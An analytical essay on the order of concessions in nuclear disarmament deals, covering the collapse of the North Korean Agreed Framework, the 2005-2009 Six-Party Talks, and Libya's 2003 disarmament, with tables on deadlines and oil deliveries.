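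- 4 October 2002: Assistant Secretary of State James Kelly's delegation confronted North Korean officials in Pyongyang about enrichment. Washington announced on 16 October that they had admitted to a programme. North Korea at first denied having said so.
- 14 November: Bush declared that the November oil shipment would be the last unless North Korea halted its weapons programmes. KEDO's board suspended deliveries from December.
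- 12 December: North Korea announced that it would restart the frozen plants, and said that the loss of the oil left it no choice.
- 31 December: the IAEA's inspectors left after North Korea expelled them.
- 10 January 2003: North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT, effective the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served all but one day of that period in 1993.

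North Korea then restarted the small reactor and reprocessed the spent rods. KEDO suspended construction in December 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and formally ended the project that May. South Korea, Japan and the other contributors had spent nearly $2 billion on the first reactor.

### North Korean cheating

Mitchell Reiss and Samore, who both later led negotiations with North Korea, told Lawrence that its cheating alone caused the framework to collapse. American intelligence had predicted in a March 1995 report that North Korea would let its programme be dismantled only if it had secretly developed another source of fissile material.

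North Korea breached the Agreed Framework by buying centrifuges for an enrichment plant, though this can fairly be questioned because the freeze covered only graphite reactors and "related facilities". It broke a separate clause, in which it had promised to "consistently take steps to implement" its 1992 declaration with South Korea. Both countries had renounced enrichment facilities in that declaration, so buying the centrifuges is hard to reconcile with the promise. The negotiators had attached no inspections, deadline or penalty to this clause.

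Lawrence doubts that North Korea planned to cheat from the start. By 1993, when it offered to trade away its reactors, it had done only modest centrifuge studies and abandoned them. The available intelligence suggests the work stayed dormant until 1997. He argues that a government determined to get the bomb would not have traded an advanced plutonium programme for a uranium programme that did not exist.

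This is a good argument that North Korea did not plan to switch from one route to the other, but it does not show that North Korea intended to disarm. In 1994 it gave up very little that it could not get back, and refusing the deal would have risked an American attack. A government that wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons could have signed for those reasons alone, then bought centrifuges when it got the chance.

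### Late American delivery

The opposing explanation is that the United States broke its side of the deal first, but the oil shortfall was too small to explain much by itself. The reactors were at least five years late, but North Korea caused some of that delay through its missile test and the long dispute over South Korean involvement. North Korea also couldn't have used much of the electricity without a new grid.

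The delays were more damaging as evidence of what the United States intended. *The United States has learned the wrong lessons from previous diplomacy* (Lawrence 2018) reports that some Washington analysts in the late 1990s said the reactors would never be built because the regime would not last. If North Korean officials believed that this was American policy, they had reason to prepare for the deal to fail.

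The United States also chose how to respond to the discovery of enrichment. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework". Bush did make further oil conditional on a halt to enrichment, so the Arms Control Association overstates the case when it argues that opponents of the deal used the finding as a reason to abandon it instead of demanding that the work stop. But Bush allowed very little time for talks, and the oil he threatened to withhold was the main benefit North Korea was then getting from the freeze. The US response led North Korea to restart its plutonium program, and its spent fuel rods already contained enough plutonium for about three bombs.

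### Reactors as a signal of normal relations

Lawrence's explanation starts with a commitment problem. The United States dealt with North Korea mainly because of its plutonium programme, so once North Korea had disarmed, it could not expect Washington to honour a written promise of normal relations. It needed the United States to do something that would be hard to back out of.

Lawrence argues that light-water reactors suited this purpose because they are expensive and take a long time to build. Construction accounts for about 70 percent of the cost of nuclear energy, so the builders spend most of the money before the plant produces anything. North Korea would then depend on foreigners for enriched fuel, technical help and insurance, and the builders would want the reactors to run safely for decades. Both delegations knew that a coal or oil plant would be cheaper, quicker to build and easier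 to connect to the grid. Lawrence thinks North Korea insisted on reactors because they would tie the two sides together for longer. Robert Gallucci, who led the American delegation, told him the project would have meant the United States was "hardwired in".

On this view, the source of the money mattered as much as the amount. North Korea wanted American reactors with American financing, and when it could not get them, it fought for an American role in KEDO. Congress saw the reactors as a bribe and tried to minimise the cost to American taxpayers. Lawrence argues that this weakened the evidence of American commitment, and that North Korea bought centrifuges as a hedge. It made the first purchases in about 1997 or 1998, when KEDO was close to insolvency, and later suspended its missile tests as KEDO's finances improved.

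The choice of reactors over conventional plants is the strongest evidence for this account. The 38 North memoir supports it, describing the project as more important to the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il as proof of American commitment than as a source of electricity, though its author had spent years working on the reactors. Reiss disagreed, calling the reactors a "shiny new toy" for the regime. So did Samore, who recalled that North Korean negotiators could explain the demand only by saying that Kim Il-sung, the country's founder, had wanted it. Prestige would also explain why North Korea cared so much about whose reactors they were.

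The timing supports Lawrence's theory less than he suggests. By his own account, North Korea did not expand its enrichment programme until 2001, the year KEDO broke ground, and the first concrete followed in 2002. If North Korea was watching construction as the signal, its hedge should have shrunk as the buildings went up. It grew instead, which suggests that the new US administration's hostility mattered more. Lawrence could reasonably answer that South Korea and Japan were paying for the construction, so it revealed little about American intentions. But that makes his theory difficult to test, because the United States never paid for a reactor.

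The end of KEDO fits the idea that a commitment is easy to abandon when it costs little. According to the 38 North memoir, Washington led the move to close it, and South Korea, which had paid a large share, joined only reluctantly. But Japan, which had also paid a great deal, followed Washington closely. Even the countries that paid had a limited financial stake. North Korea was to repay the cost over 20 years without interest, starting three years after each reactor was complete. At an interest rate of 5 percent, those repayments would have been worth less than 60 percent of what the builders spent, even if North Korea paid in full.

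### Which faults belong to the order

Several of the problems would have arisen whatever the order of the concessions. Some came from the deal's scope. It left missiles out, yet a missile test was enough to reduce its funding and political support, and it banned enrichment only by reference to another document. The $30 million ceiling, KEDO's debts and the unrealistic completion date were problems with how the deal was carried out.

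The order made both kinds of fault worse, because it tied full inspections to progress on the reactors. Each year of delay in construction also delayed when North Korea had to open its programme to the IAEA. If the reactors had been on schedule for 2003, full compliance would have been due years before the confrontation over enrichment. Inspectors might still have missed a small centrifuge programme at a secret site, but North Korea would have had to either run a greater risk of discovery or openly refuse access. Under the actual schedule, it could avoid both without breaking the terms on inspections.

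Most of the disputes arose over the reactors and the inspections tied to them, as the theory of small steps predicts. The theory explains the deal's collapse less well. It implies that North Korea should have kept the deal going for longer, because it was still receiving oil, though often late, and had both reactors to gain. The deal ended when the United States decided to stop supplying oil after discovering activity that the schedule did not cover.

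The United States probably could not have got inspections first in 1994. North Korean negotiators had said that they needed to keep their leverage "until the bitter end", and Samore's testimony suggests that holding out for inspections would have meant no freeze. The timing of the spent fuel rods' removal is a more serious criticism of the order the negotiators chose. The rods were the one part of the programme that the United States could have shipped out within a few years, and after April 2000 they were in cans at Yongbyon, ready to move. But the schedule kept them in North Korea until nuclear components arrived for a reactor whose foundations had not been laid.

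## The Six-Party Talks: action for action from 2005 to 2009

China convened the Six-Party Talks in August 2003, seven months after North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT. By then North Korea had extracted the plutonium from the spent fuel rods that had remained at Yongbyon under the Agreed Framework.

The first three rounds failed because each side wanted the other to go first, as Snyder (2007) describes in *Six-Party Talks*. The Bush administration insisted on complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement, partly because it hoped to repeat the deal Libya had just accepted, while North Korea wanted a reward for freezing its nuclear program. After June 2004 the talks stopped for a year. They resumed once the United States agreed to meet North Korea one to one, and Christopher Hill, the new chief US negotiator, met Vice Foreign Minister Kim Gye Gwan in Beijing in July 2005.

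### The 2005 Joint Statement

The six governments issued a Joint Statement on 19 September 2005 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China*, 2005). North Korea committed to abandoning "all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and to returning to the NPT and to IAEA safeguards "at an early date". The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking North Korea, and it and the other four governments said they were willing to provide energy aid. South Korea repeated an offer of 2 million kilowatts of electricity, equal to the planned output of the two reactors in the Agreed Framework.

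The fifth point committed the parties to proceed in phases under the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". Snyder considers this another name for North Korea's long-standing tit-for-tat approach to the United States, and reads it as requiring both sides to act at the same time.

The statement did not pair any specific action with another. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2005) noted that the negotiators had put off deciding the order of steps, and how to verify them, until a meeting in November. The negotiators had also hidden a dispute about order by agreeing to discuss a light-water reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time". North Korea immediately said that it would not rejoin the NPT until it had the reactor, and the United States said that it would not discuss one until North Korea had rejoined.

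### Banco Delta Asia

A second dispute had begun four days before the Joint Statement. On 15 September 2005 the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, a "money laundering concern". It alleged that the bank served North Korean agencies and front companies involved in crimes such as drug trafficking. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the Macau authorities took over the bank and froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. Other banks then cut back their dealings with North Korea.

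When the talks met briefly in November, Kim talked mainly about the frozen money. The United States replied that this was a law enforcement matter unrelated to the negotiations. North Korea then stayed away from the talks for a year. It test-fired missiles in July 2006 and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October. The UN Security Council responded with sanctions and a legally binding demand that North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

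North Korea had announced in February 2005 that it possessed nuclear weapons, seven months before the Treasury acted, so the freeze alone does not explain the test. But the dispute closed the one forum in which the other governments might have bargained for a delay.

The test changed American tactics. Hill met Kim again within weeks, and in January 2007 the two reached an understanding in Berlin that led to a new agreement in February. Critics in the United States accused Bush of rewarding the test. Snyder gives more weight to pressure on North Korea, since China had restricted financial transactions with it and withheld economic cooperation. Pressure and American flexibility probably both mattered, because North Korea was isolated when it returned to the talks and found the Americans more willing to deal.

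The Berlin understanding included an American promise about the bank, but the published February agreement does not mention it. Hill told reporters that the United States would resolve the matter within 30 days (Kerr 2007, *Initial Pact Reached to End North Korean Nuclear Weapons Program*). On 19 March a Treasury official announced that the money would be moved to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing, but the transfer did not happen. Kerr (2007), in *North Korea Talks Stalled by Banking Dispute*, reported that North Korean negotiators refused to discuss anything else until the money reached the account, and that the reactor at Yongbyon was apparently still running.

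The United States could not keep this promise by itself. The Treasury's action had worked by making other banks afraid to handle North Korean money, and they remained afraid even when Washington wanted the money moved. The Bank of China refused to accept it. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the funds to Russia's central bank, which sent them to a commercial bank in the Russian Far East. Snyder could not tell whether the United States had promised only to release the money or also to find a way to transfer it, because nobody had published the terms.

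The frozen $25 million was small compared with the rest of the deal. In 2007 the US government happened to set aside the same amount to send North Korea 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. At that price, the million tonnes promised in the February agreement would have cost about $500 million, 20 times as much. The International Crisis Group's *After the North Korea Nuclear Breakthrough* (2007) cites the bank issue as a seemingly simple step that delayed the whole process.

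This fits poorly with the theory of small steps, which predicts trouble at large or indivisible steps. One explanation is that the amount of money didn't reflect what was at stake. Hill said North Korea saw the money as a test of whether the United States would keep its side of the February deal, and North Korea also wanted to use the international banking system again. Even so, anyone ranking the steps by price in 2005 would have put this one near the bottom.

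The dispute also let the reactor run longer. At 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, it could have made up to 11 kilograms, enough for almost two bombs, between the Joint Statement and the reactor's shutdown in July 2007.

### The two plans of 2007

The plan of 13 February had two phases. In the first, lasting 60 days, North Korea would shut down and seal Yongbyon, readmit the IAEA's inspectors and discuss a list of its nuclear programmes. The other parties would begin delivering 50,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. North Korean negotiators had insisted that the plan specify the amount.

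The American promises were looser. The United States would "begin the process" of taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Among other things, the listing requires the United States to block World Bank loans to North Korea. It would also "advance the process" of ending restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act, a law that lets the president limit commerce with hostile states. These promises were harder to verify than a reactor shutdown, which inspectors can check, because almost any meeting could count as beginning a process.

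In the second phase, North Korea would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable all its existing nuclear facilities in exchange for up to 950,000 more tonnes of oil or its equivalent. The plan did not cover any weapons North Korea had made or the plutonium it had already separated, which Kerr estimated was enough for up to 11 bombs.

The plan also did not create legal obligations. The American Society of International Law's *Six-Party Talks Produce Action Plan on North Korean Nuclear Disarmament* (2007) describes it as an unsigned political commitment, so the treaty rules on remedies for a breach did not apply. The UN sanctions were binding, and only the Security Council could lift them, so the United States could offer to remove its own restrictions but could not promise normal trade.

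North Korea shut Yongbyon in July, three months late. *NK Shuts Down Reactor; Talks Progress* (Crail, 2007) reports that the IAEA confirmed the closure of five facilities, sealed parts of the complex and installed surveillance equipment. The inspectors also found no new work on the two large reactors that North Korea had abandoned under the Agreed Framework. South Korea supplied the first 50,000 tonnes of oil that month. Hill had said that the shutdown must come first, but the oil began to arrive slightly before it. Nobody treated this as a problem, and it mattered little who went first once both sides were ready to make a small exchange.

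The United States was slower with its own first-phase step, which was to begin removing North Korea from the terrorism list. The plan had set the same 60-day limit for that step as for the shutdown, but in August a State Department official told Crail that the United States was not ready to begin until North Korea did more. The promise required so little that American officials could say that explaining the requirements to North Korea counted as beginning.

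A second agreement, dated 3 October 2007, set out the next phase. *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gave North Korea (the DPRK) until 31 December to disable the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel fabrication plant, and to provide a "complete and correct declaration" of its nuclear programmes. North Korea also repeated a promise not to transfer nuclear technology. The United States would lead the disablement, pay the initial cost, and carry out its promises on sanctions "in parallel with the DPRK's actions".

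The text never mentions uranium enrichment. A draft from late September had called for a declaration in two stages, the first of which would have included information about enrichment. Crail (2007), in *Deadline Set for Yongbyon Disablement*, found that the negotiators dropped this reference because North Korea insisted. Hill still said he expected the issue to be resolved by the end of the year. The omission repeated a weakness of the Agreed Framework, which had covered enrichment only by reference to another document.

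The table shows when each step was due and when it happened.

| Step | Due | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release of the frozen bank money | March 2007, by Hill's public promise | June 2007 |
| Shutdown and seals at Yongbyon | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| First oil | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| Start of removal from the terrorism list | April 2007 | Notice to Congress in June 2008, removal in October 2008 |
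| Disablement of three plants | December 2007 | Incomplete when work ended in April 2009 |
| Declaration | December 2007 | June 2008, with enrichment left out |
| Rest of the million tonnes | No date in either text | About three-quarters of the total by March 2009 |
| Written rules for checking the declaration | Absent from both plans | Never agreed |

### How much oil for how much disablement

American teams began supervising the disablement in November 2007, and the State Department paid the North Korean workers. The work ranged from cutting pipes to emptying the reactor. The United States counted 11 disablement actions, but Yongbyon officials had told Hecker there were 12.

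Neither agreement specified how much oil North Korea would receive for each of these actions. The February plan left the "detailed modalities" of the aid to a working group. The two sides also interpreted the action-for-action principle differently. Hill told Congress in 2008 that North Korea received something only as it moved forward on its own commitments, which implies that North Korea had to act before it was rewarded. North Korea understood the principle to mean that both sides should move at the same pace.

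Oil deliveries could not keep pace with disablement on the agreed schedule. North Korea's ports and storage tanks could take only about 50,000 tonnes of oil a month. In October, 900,000 of the million tonnes remained, and the parties decided to supply half of that as equivalents, such as steel and equipment for refurbishing power stations. Unloading the other 450,000 tonnes would still have taken nine months, while North Korea had less than three months to disable its plants.

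When aid deliveries lagged, North Korea slowed the removal of fuel rods from the reactor, the part of the work it could most easily adjust. At first its crews took out about 80 rods a day, a rate that would have emptied the reactor in 100 days. Early in 2008 they cut this to 30 a day, which would have stretched the job to nearly nine months. In July North Korea complained that it had done more than 80 percent of the disablement and received only 40 percent of the aid.

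That comparison depends on how one counts. Eight of the 11 actions were complete, but the unfinished ones included emptying the reactor, which mattered far more than most of the others. Cutting a cooling pipe also has no market price to compare with that of a tonne of oil. Both governments could claim to be ahead because they had never agreed how to measure progress.

The International Crisis Group had proposed a remedy in April 2007 that matched North Korean steps with concessions in eight explicit pairs. For example, North Korea would get planning for energy aid in return for its declaration, and an end to UN sanctions in return for dismantlement. The list would have removed some of the arguments about what each side owed, but it would not have settled whether a declaration was complete.

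### What North Korea received

Published figures for the oil differ, mostly because they describe different dates. The total promised was always the equivalent of one million tonnes, of which each of the five other parties was to provide 200,000. The February plan left 950,000 tonnes after the first shipment. The October figure was 900,000 because China had delivered another 50,000 in September. The Crisis Group mistakenly described the 950,000 tonnes as being in return for "full denuclearisation", when the plan offered them for the declaration and disablement.

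*Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2010), a report for Congress, lists deliveries up to March 2009. The last column here shows each country's share minus those deliveries.

| Donor | All deliveries (tonnes) | Of which fuel oil (tonnes) | Undelivered (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Russia | 200,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| China | 200,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
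| South Korea | 145,110 | 50,000 | 54,890 |
| Japan | 0 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Total | 745,110 | 500,000 | 254,890 |

North Korea therefore received 745,110 tonnes, about 75 percent of the total. Manyin and Nikitin's table lists the undelivered amount as 310,000 tonnes, but its rows add up to only 255,000. The difference of 55,000 is the amount South Korea still owed, so they may have counted it twice. The error remains in the edition they published four years later (Manyin and Nikitin 2014).

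Japan accounts for almost four-fifths of the shortfall. The four governments that did contribute delivered 93 percent of their combined share. Japan refused to send any oil until North Korea resolved the cases of Japanese citizens whom its agents had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s. To prevent this kind of blockage, the February plan had provided that progress in one working group should not affect the others. But it also required the parties to carry out the groups' plans "as a whole in a coordinated manner", which implied that progress in one group could depend on the others. In 2008 the United States looked for other donors, and Australia and New Zealand reportedly offered $10 million each, enough for about 30,000 tonnes per country.

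The United States delivered its oil slowly but in full. USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had contracted for 100,000 tonnes by March 2008 (USAID 2008), and the United States had shipped all 200,000 tonnes by December. It spent $146 million on the oil and had approved about $45 million for disablement. Money was therefore a smaller problem than under the Agreed Framework. Manyin and Nikitin attribute the stops and starts mainly to disputes over verification and the terrorism list.

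### The declaration and how to check it

North Korea handed its declaration to China on 26 June 2008, almost six months late. The declaration covered the plutonium programme. In a separate confidential document, North Korea only acknowledged American concerns about enrichment and about the help it had allegedly given Syria to build a reactor. The same day, Bush lifted the restrictions under the Trading with the Enemy Act and gave Congress the required 45 days' notice that he intended to take North Korea off the terrorism list.

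The next day North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of foreign television crews. The disablement list had required only the removal of the tower's wooden interior. The demolition was easy to see and impossible to undo, but the tower was one of the cheapest parts of the plant to replace. When North Korea later restarted the reactor, it used river water for cooling instead of rebuilding the tower.

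The 45 days ended on 11 August, and the United States did not act. It now wanted North Korea to first accept a written protocol for checking the declaration. In its draft, the United States demanded "full access to any site, facility or location" relevant to the nuclear programme. According to press reports at the time, US negotiators had considered these terms hopeless, but more senior officials had overruled them.

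The most contested item was sampling. Laboratory tests on material from the reactor and its waste can show roughly how much plutonium a plant has made, so inspectors can use them to check operating records that the plant's owner could have altered. North Korea had refused similar measurements in 1995. It saw sampling as exposing how large its arsenal could be while it still faced a hostile superpower. Without sampling, the United States had little way to tell whether North Korea had declared all its plutonium.

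North Korea argued that the United States had added a condition. Its reading of the text was reasonable, because neither 2007 agreement made removal from the list depend on a verification protocol. The United States answered that a "complete and correct" declaration is worthless if nobody may check it. That is also reasonable, but it was a reason to write verification rules into the October 2007 agreement, before the United States had made concessions in return for the declaration.

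In August North Korea halted disablement. In September it had the IAEA's seals and cameras removed from the reprocessing plant and barred inspectors from it. Hill went to Pyongyang at the start of October, and on 11 October the United States took North Korea off the list. The State Department said the two sides had agreed on access to declared sites, access to undeclared sites by mutual consent, and sampling. Disablement resumed and the inspectors returned.

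Some of what the State Department announced rested on spoken assurances. In November North Korea said it had agreed in writing only to site visits, checks of documents and interviews with technicians. The six delegations met in Beijing in December to put the verification rules in writing, but they failed and never met again.

By that time the United States had little left to withhold. It had removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, lifted the trade restrictions and shipped all the oil it had promised. It could threaten to withhold the rewards for the third phase, which was to cover dismantlement and the removal of spent fuel, but the parties had not yet specified those rewards. It could also have put North Korea back on the list, but it did not do so until November 2017. A step that looks reversible may be hard to reverse if doing so means admitting that the original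 decision was a mistake.

Holding out in October 2008 would also have had a downside, because North Korea was preparing to reprocess again and removal from the list stopped it for six months. The more avoidable mistake came a year earlier. In October 2007 the United States still had the removal and nearly all its oil to offer, and might have been able to trade them for written rules on verification. North Korea might well have refused, as it had refused to let the text mention enrichment, but then the United States would have learned about the disagreement before making those concessions.

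The final break came after North Korea launched a long-range rocket on 5 April 2009 and the Security Council condemned the launch. North Korea then left the talks and expelled the inspectors, and on 25 May it tested a second nuclear device. The verification dispute had already stopped progress, but it doesn't explain why North Korea abandoned the deal in April. Kim Jong Il had suffered a stroke in August 2008 and was preparing his son to succeed him, which may have made a display of strength more attractive than fuel oil.

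### What the shutdown achieved

Defenders of the process can point out that it stopped the plutonium plant and partly disabled it. Inspectors or American technicians were at Yongbyon for most of the 21 months from July 2007 to April 2009, when the reactor, if running, could have made about 10 kilograms of plutonium. The reactor stayed shut until 2013. Over the six years from 2007, it could have made up to 37 kilograms, enough for six bombs.

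The deal accounts for only part of the longer period. Hill told the Senate in 2008 that if North Korea completed all 11 disablement actions, it would need more than 12 months to restore the plants, and Hecker's highest estimate was 18 months. North Korea left the reactor idle for four years after it expelled the inspectors, so for most of that time it presumably chose not to run the reactor.

Comparing the restarts after the two deals roughly shows what disablement added to a simple freeze. When the Agreed Framework collapsed at the end of 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's equipment in three days, had the reactor running normally about a month later, and finished reprocessing by the end of June 2003. In 2009 the reprocessing plant recovered just as fast. North Korea announced that the plant was working again about ten days after it expelled the inspectors, and that it had finished reprocessing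 by the end of August. Disablement may have delayed the reactor's restart by a year or more, but it hardly delayed reprocessing.

Emptying the reactor was the most important disablement action, because a reactor without fuel cannot make plutonium. But it also helped North Korea by moving several thousand irradiated rods into a storage pond near a plant that could extract their plutonium. As in the Agreed Framework, the parties had left removing the rods from the country to a later phase, and North Korea reprocessed them in 2009.

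Sending the rods abroad earlier would have faced financial and legal obstacles. The US Department of Energy's nuclear security agency estimated that disablement could have cost up to $360 million if it included packing and disposing of the spent fuel and separated plutonium. After the 2006 test, American law also barred the department from spending its own money in North Korea without a presidential waiver. Congress authorised a waiver in 2008, but Bush never used it, and the 2009 test cancelled it under the law's terms.

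A longer halt might have done more damage through lack of maintenance. In February 2008 Yongbyon officials told Hecker that they would lose the ability to restart the plants if restrictions on maintenance lasted long enough, but they did not say how long. A freeze can therefore become harder to reverse each year, provided that inspectors stay to make sure nobody does repairs. North Korea ended the arrangement before the plants decayed that far. It shut the reactor again in December 2018, shortly before a summit with the United States, and restarted it in 2021.

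The halt also did not limit uranium enrichment. In November 2010, only 19 months after American teams had left, North Korea showed Hecker a hall of centrifuges inside the fuel fabrication plant, one of the three facilities those teams had worked to disable.

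## Libya from 2003: disarmament within months, relief in stages

In August 2003, the month China convened the Six-Party Talks, Libya agreed to pay $2.7 billion to the families of the 270 people killed in the December 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The payment was one of the last steps in a staged bargain that had begun five years earlier. Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, had already seen how that bargain turned out when he renounced his chemical and nuclear weapons programmes in December 2003.

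### The Lockerbie bargain

The United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with the bombing in 1991. Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, list the five demands that followed: Libya had to hand over the suspects, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and give up terrorism. When Libya did not comply, the UN Security Council banned flights and arms sales to the country. In 1993 it also froze some Libyan funds and restricted sales of oil equipment.

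In 1998 the United States and Britain proposed trying the Lockerbie suspects in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Gaddafi had suggested a trial in a neutral country six years earlier. The two governments made the offer partly because African and Arab states were pressing to end the sanctions, and Madeleine Albright, then secretary of state, later wrote that the prospects for maintaining them had dimmed. Under a Security Council resolution, the UN would suspend its sanctions as soon as the suspects arrived for trial, but would lift them permanently only once Libya had met the remaining demands. The United States kept its own sanctions, which it linked to Libya's weapons programmes.

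Gaddafi suspected that the trial was a first step towards removing him, but he agreed to it after UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and South African President Nelson Mandela passed on assurances about how investigators would treat the two men. Libya handed them over on 5 April 1999, and the Council suspended its sanctions immediately. The court convicted one of them in January 2001. On 15 August 2003 Libya accepted responsibility and agreed to the compensation, and on 12 September the Council lifted the sanctions.

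Libya also paid compensation in stages, according to *Disarming Libya* (Squassoni and Feickert 2004), a report for the US Congress. Each family of a Lockerbie bombing victim would get $4 million when UN sanctions ended, $4 million when US sanctions ended, and $2 million when the United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. If Washington missed a deadline, which Libya moved from April to July 2004, each family would get only $1 million more after the first instalment. The families had been the strongest domestic opponents of any compromise with Libya. The schedule gave them a reason to want one, and in June 2004 a group of them urged Washington to end the penalties.

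Gaddafi had therefore twice done what was demanded of him and then received relief, once on the same day and once within a month. But both times the relief came from the UN. The United States abstained when the Security Council lifted the sanctions, and its ambassador said that American sanctions would stay, partly because of Libya's weapons programmes.

While Libya was meeting the terms of the Lockerbie deal, it was also buying equipment to enrich uranium. It acquired 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more in 1997, and in 2000 it ordered 10,000 of a better model. According to the Arms Control Association, Libya also stepped up its search for chemical weapons supplies after the UN suspended sanctions, so the first relief may have helped it rearm.

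In May 1999 Libyan officials offered to give up their chemical weapons, but American negotiators replied that the Lockerbie bombing had to be dealt with before any such talks. That choice may have delayed disarmament by four years, although the offer did not include the nuclear programme, which Libya had revived in 1995.

### The secret talks of 2003

*Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey 2017) reconstructs the weapons talks from memoirs and interviews with nine former officials. On 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began, a British intelligence officer flew to Washington with a message from Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and his foreign intelligence chief, Musa Kusa. They wanted to "clear the air" about Libya's weapons and used a channel the intelligence agencies had set up to discuss Lockerbie.

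Libya wanted relief first. At a meeting in April, Kusa asked for a sign of good faith and did not mention verification. Stephen Kappes, the CIA officer who led the talks for the United States, answered that Washington would offer nothing until it could verify that the programmes were gone. Meetings in May and August ended in the same disagreement. In September, Gaddafi received Kappes in Tripoli and objected to the word "inspections", though he thought "visits" by experts might be acceptable.

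The talks were still stuck when American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear official who ran a smuggling network. On 3 October German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where they removed five containers holding thousands of parts. Four days later a British officer confronted the Libyans with the evidence. They said that people who knew nothing of the talks had placed the order before the talks began. They then agreed to admit a team of American and British experts.

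During the first visit, from 19 to 29 October, the Libyans gave only partial answers. In late November, Kappes and his British counterpart presented more evidence. During a second visit, from 1 to 12 December, Libyan officials admitted having a nuclear weapons programme and 25 tons of mustard agent, a chemical that blisters the skin and lungs. They also showed the visitors nuclear weapon designs that Khan had supplied.

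By then Libya had told its adversaries what it owned and where much of it was, without an agreement or any relief. This was a large concession that it could not take back. George Tenet, the CIA's director, thought the Libyans realised at about this time that they could not turn back.

The two sides met in London on 16 December to agree on a public statement. The Libyans first raised the lifting of sanctions, but Robert Joseph of the US National Security Council refused to discuss it. After six hours, the Libyans accepted wording on each type of weapon. British Prime Minister Tony Blair telephoned Gaddafi on 18 December and told him both governments would respond positively to a clear statement. Libya's foreign minister made the statement the next day. Libya promised to eliminate its chemical and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and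 to allow immediate inspections.

Members of the Bush administration credited the invasion of Iraq or the seizure of the ship for Libya's decision to disarm. Jentleson and Whytock give more credit to diplomacy backed by sanctions, and to Libya's economic troubles. Libya had made tentative approaches in 1992 and 1999, and it opened the 2003 channel before the Iraq war had shown any result, so neither event can explain why it wanted a deal. The seizure helps explain why Libya accepted the order of concessions the United States wanted, because it had resisted verification for six months and gave way within days of the seizure.

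### Was relief part of the deal?

American officials contradicted one another about what they had offered Libya, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lifts More Sanctions on Libya* documents. In December 2003 a senior administration official said there had been no specific discussions about lifting sanctions. Flynt Leverett, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, wrote in January 2004 that the United States had offered to lift them as "an explicit quid pro quo" for disarmament. In February Secretary of State Colin Powell implied to Congress that American officials had explicitly held out the prospect of lifting sanctions. In September Paula DeSutter, the assistant secretary responsible for verification, told Congress that Libya had received no specific promises or rewards (DeSutter (2004), in *Completion of Verification Work in Libya*).

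Leverett may not have known what was said in the secret talks, since he is not among the three people at the National Security Council whom Tobey names as knowing about them. Joseph's refusal to discuss sanctions in London also fits the official denial, at least if "specific" is read narrowly. But Libya had little need for a secret offer, because the United States had publicly tied its sanctions to Libya's weapons for years, and had done so again at the UN three months before the London meeting. Most likely, everyone at the meeting expected relief to follow disarmament but had not agreed on which relief, or when.

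The deal was simpler to carry out than the Six-Party agreements because it had no written list of steps for each side, so Libya and the United States could not quarrel over which of them had done more. But Libya also had no text to cite if the relief fell short of what it expected.

The public statements of 19 December 2003 were warm and general. US President George W. Bush said that leaders who gave up such weapons would find "an open path to better relations" with the United States, according to The Washington Times (2003). The Independent reported Blair as saying that Libya's actions entitled it to "rejoin the international community". Bush also offered to help build a freer and more prosperous Libya if it made internal reforms.

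Neither leader publicly promised to protect Gaddafi's government or to leave it alone, though Libya had wanted such an assurance. In March, Saif al-Islam reportedly asked for an assurance that the United States would not try to overthrow his father. In October, Gaddafi asked Kappes whether he could trust Bush, and Kappes said he could if Libya disarmed. In its own statement on the deal, which appears in the Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003), Libya claimed that after the Lockerbie agreement it had "ascertained that there wasn't a secret agenda" against it. Saif al-Islam later said that the discreet handling of the *BBC China* had persuaded his father that the Americans did not mean to humiliate him.

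These reasons for trust fall well short of a guarantee. In 2005 the United States stated in writing that it had no intention of attacking North Korea, which gave up much less than Libya. Libya's nearest equivalent was a British pledge in June 2006 to seek Security Council action if another state attacked Libya with chemical or biological weapons, and to help strengthen Libya's defences.

### Three rounds of removal and relief

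On 5 January 2004 Bush renewed the national emergency that had been the legal basis for many of the sanctions since 1986. He told Congress that Libya's declaration "must be followed by verification of concrete steps". American and British teams arrived in Libya on 18 January and began by removing what would be most dangerous in the wrong hands. The nuclear weapon designs left for the United States on 22 January. A few days later an American military aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride (the gas that centrifuges enrich), two complete advanced centrifuges and the guidance sets from Libya's Scud-C missiles.

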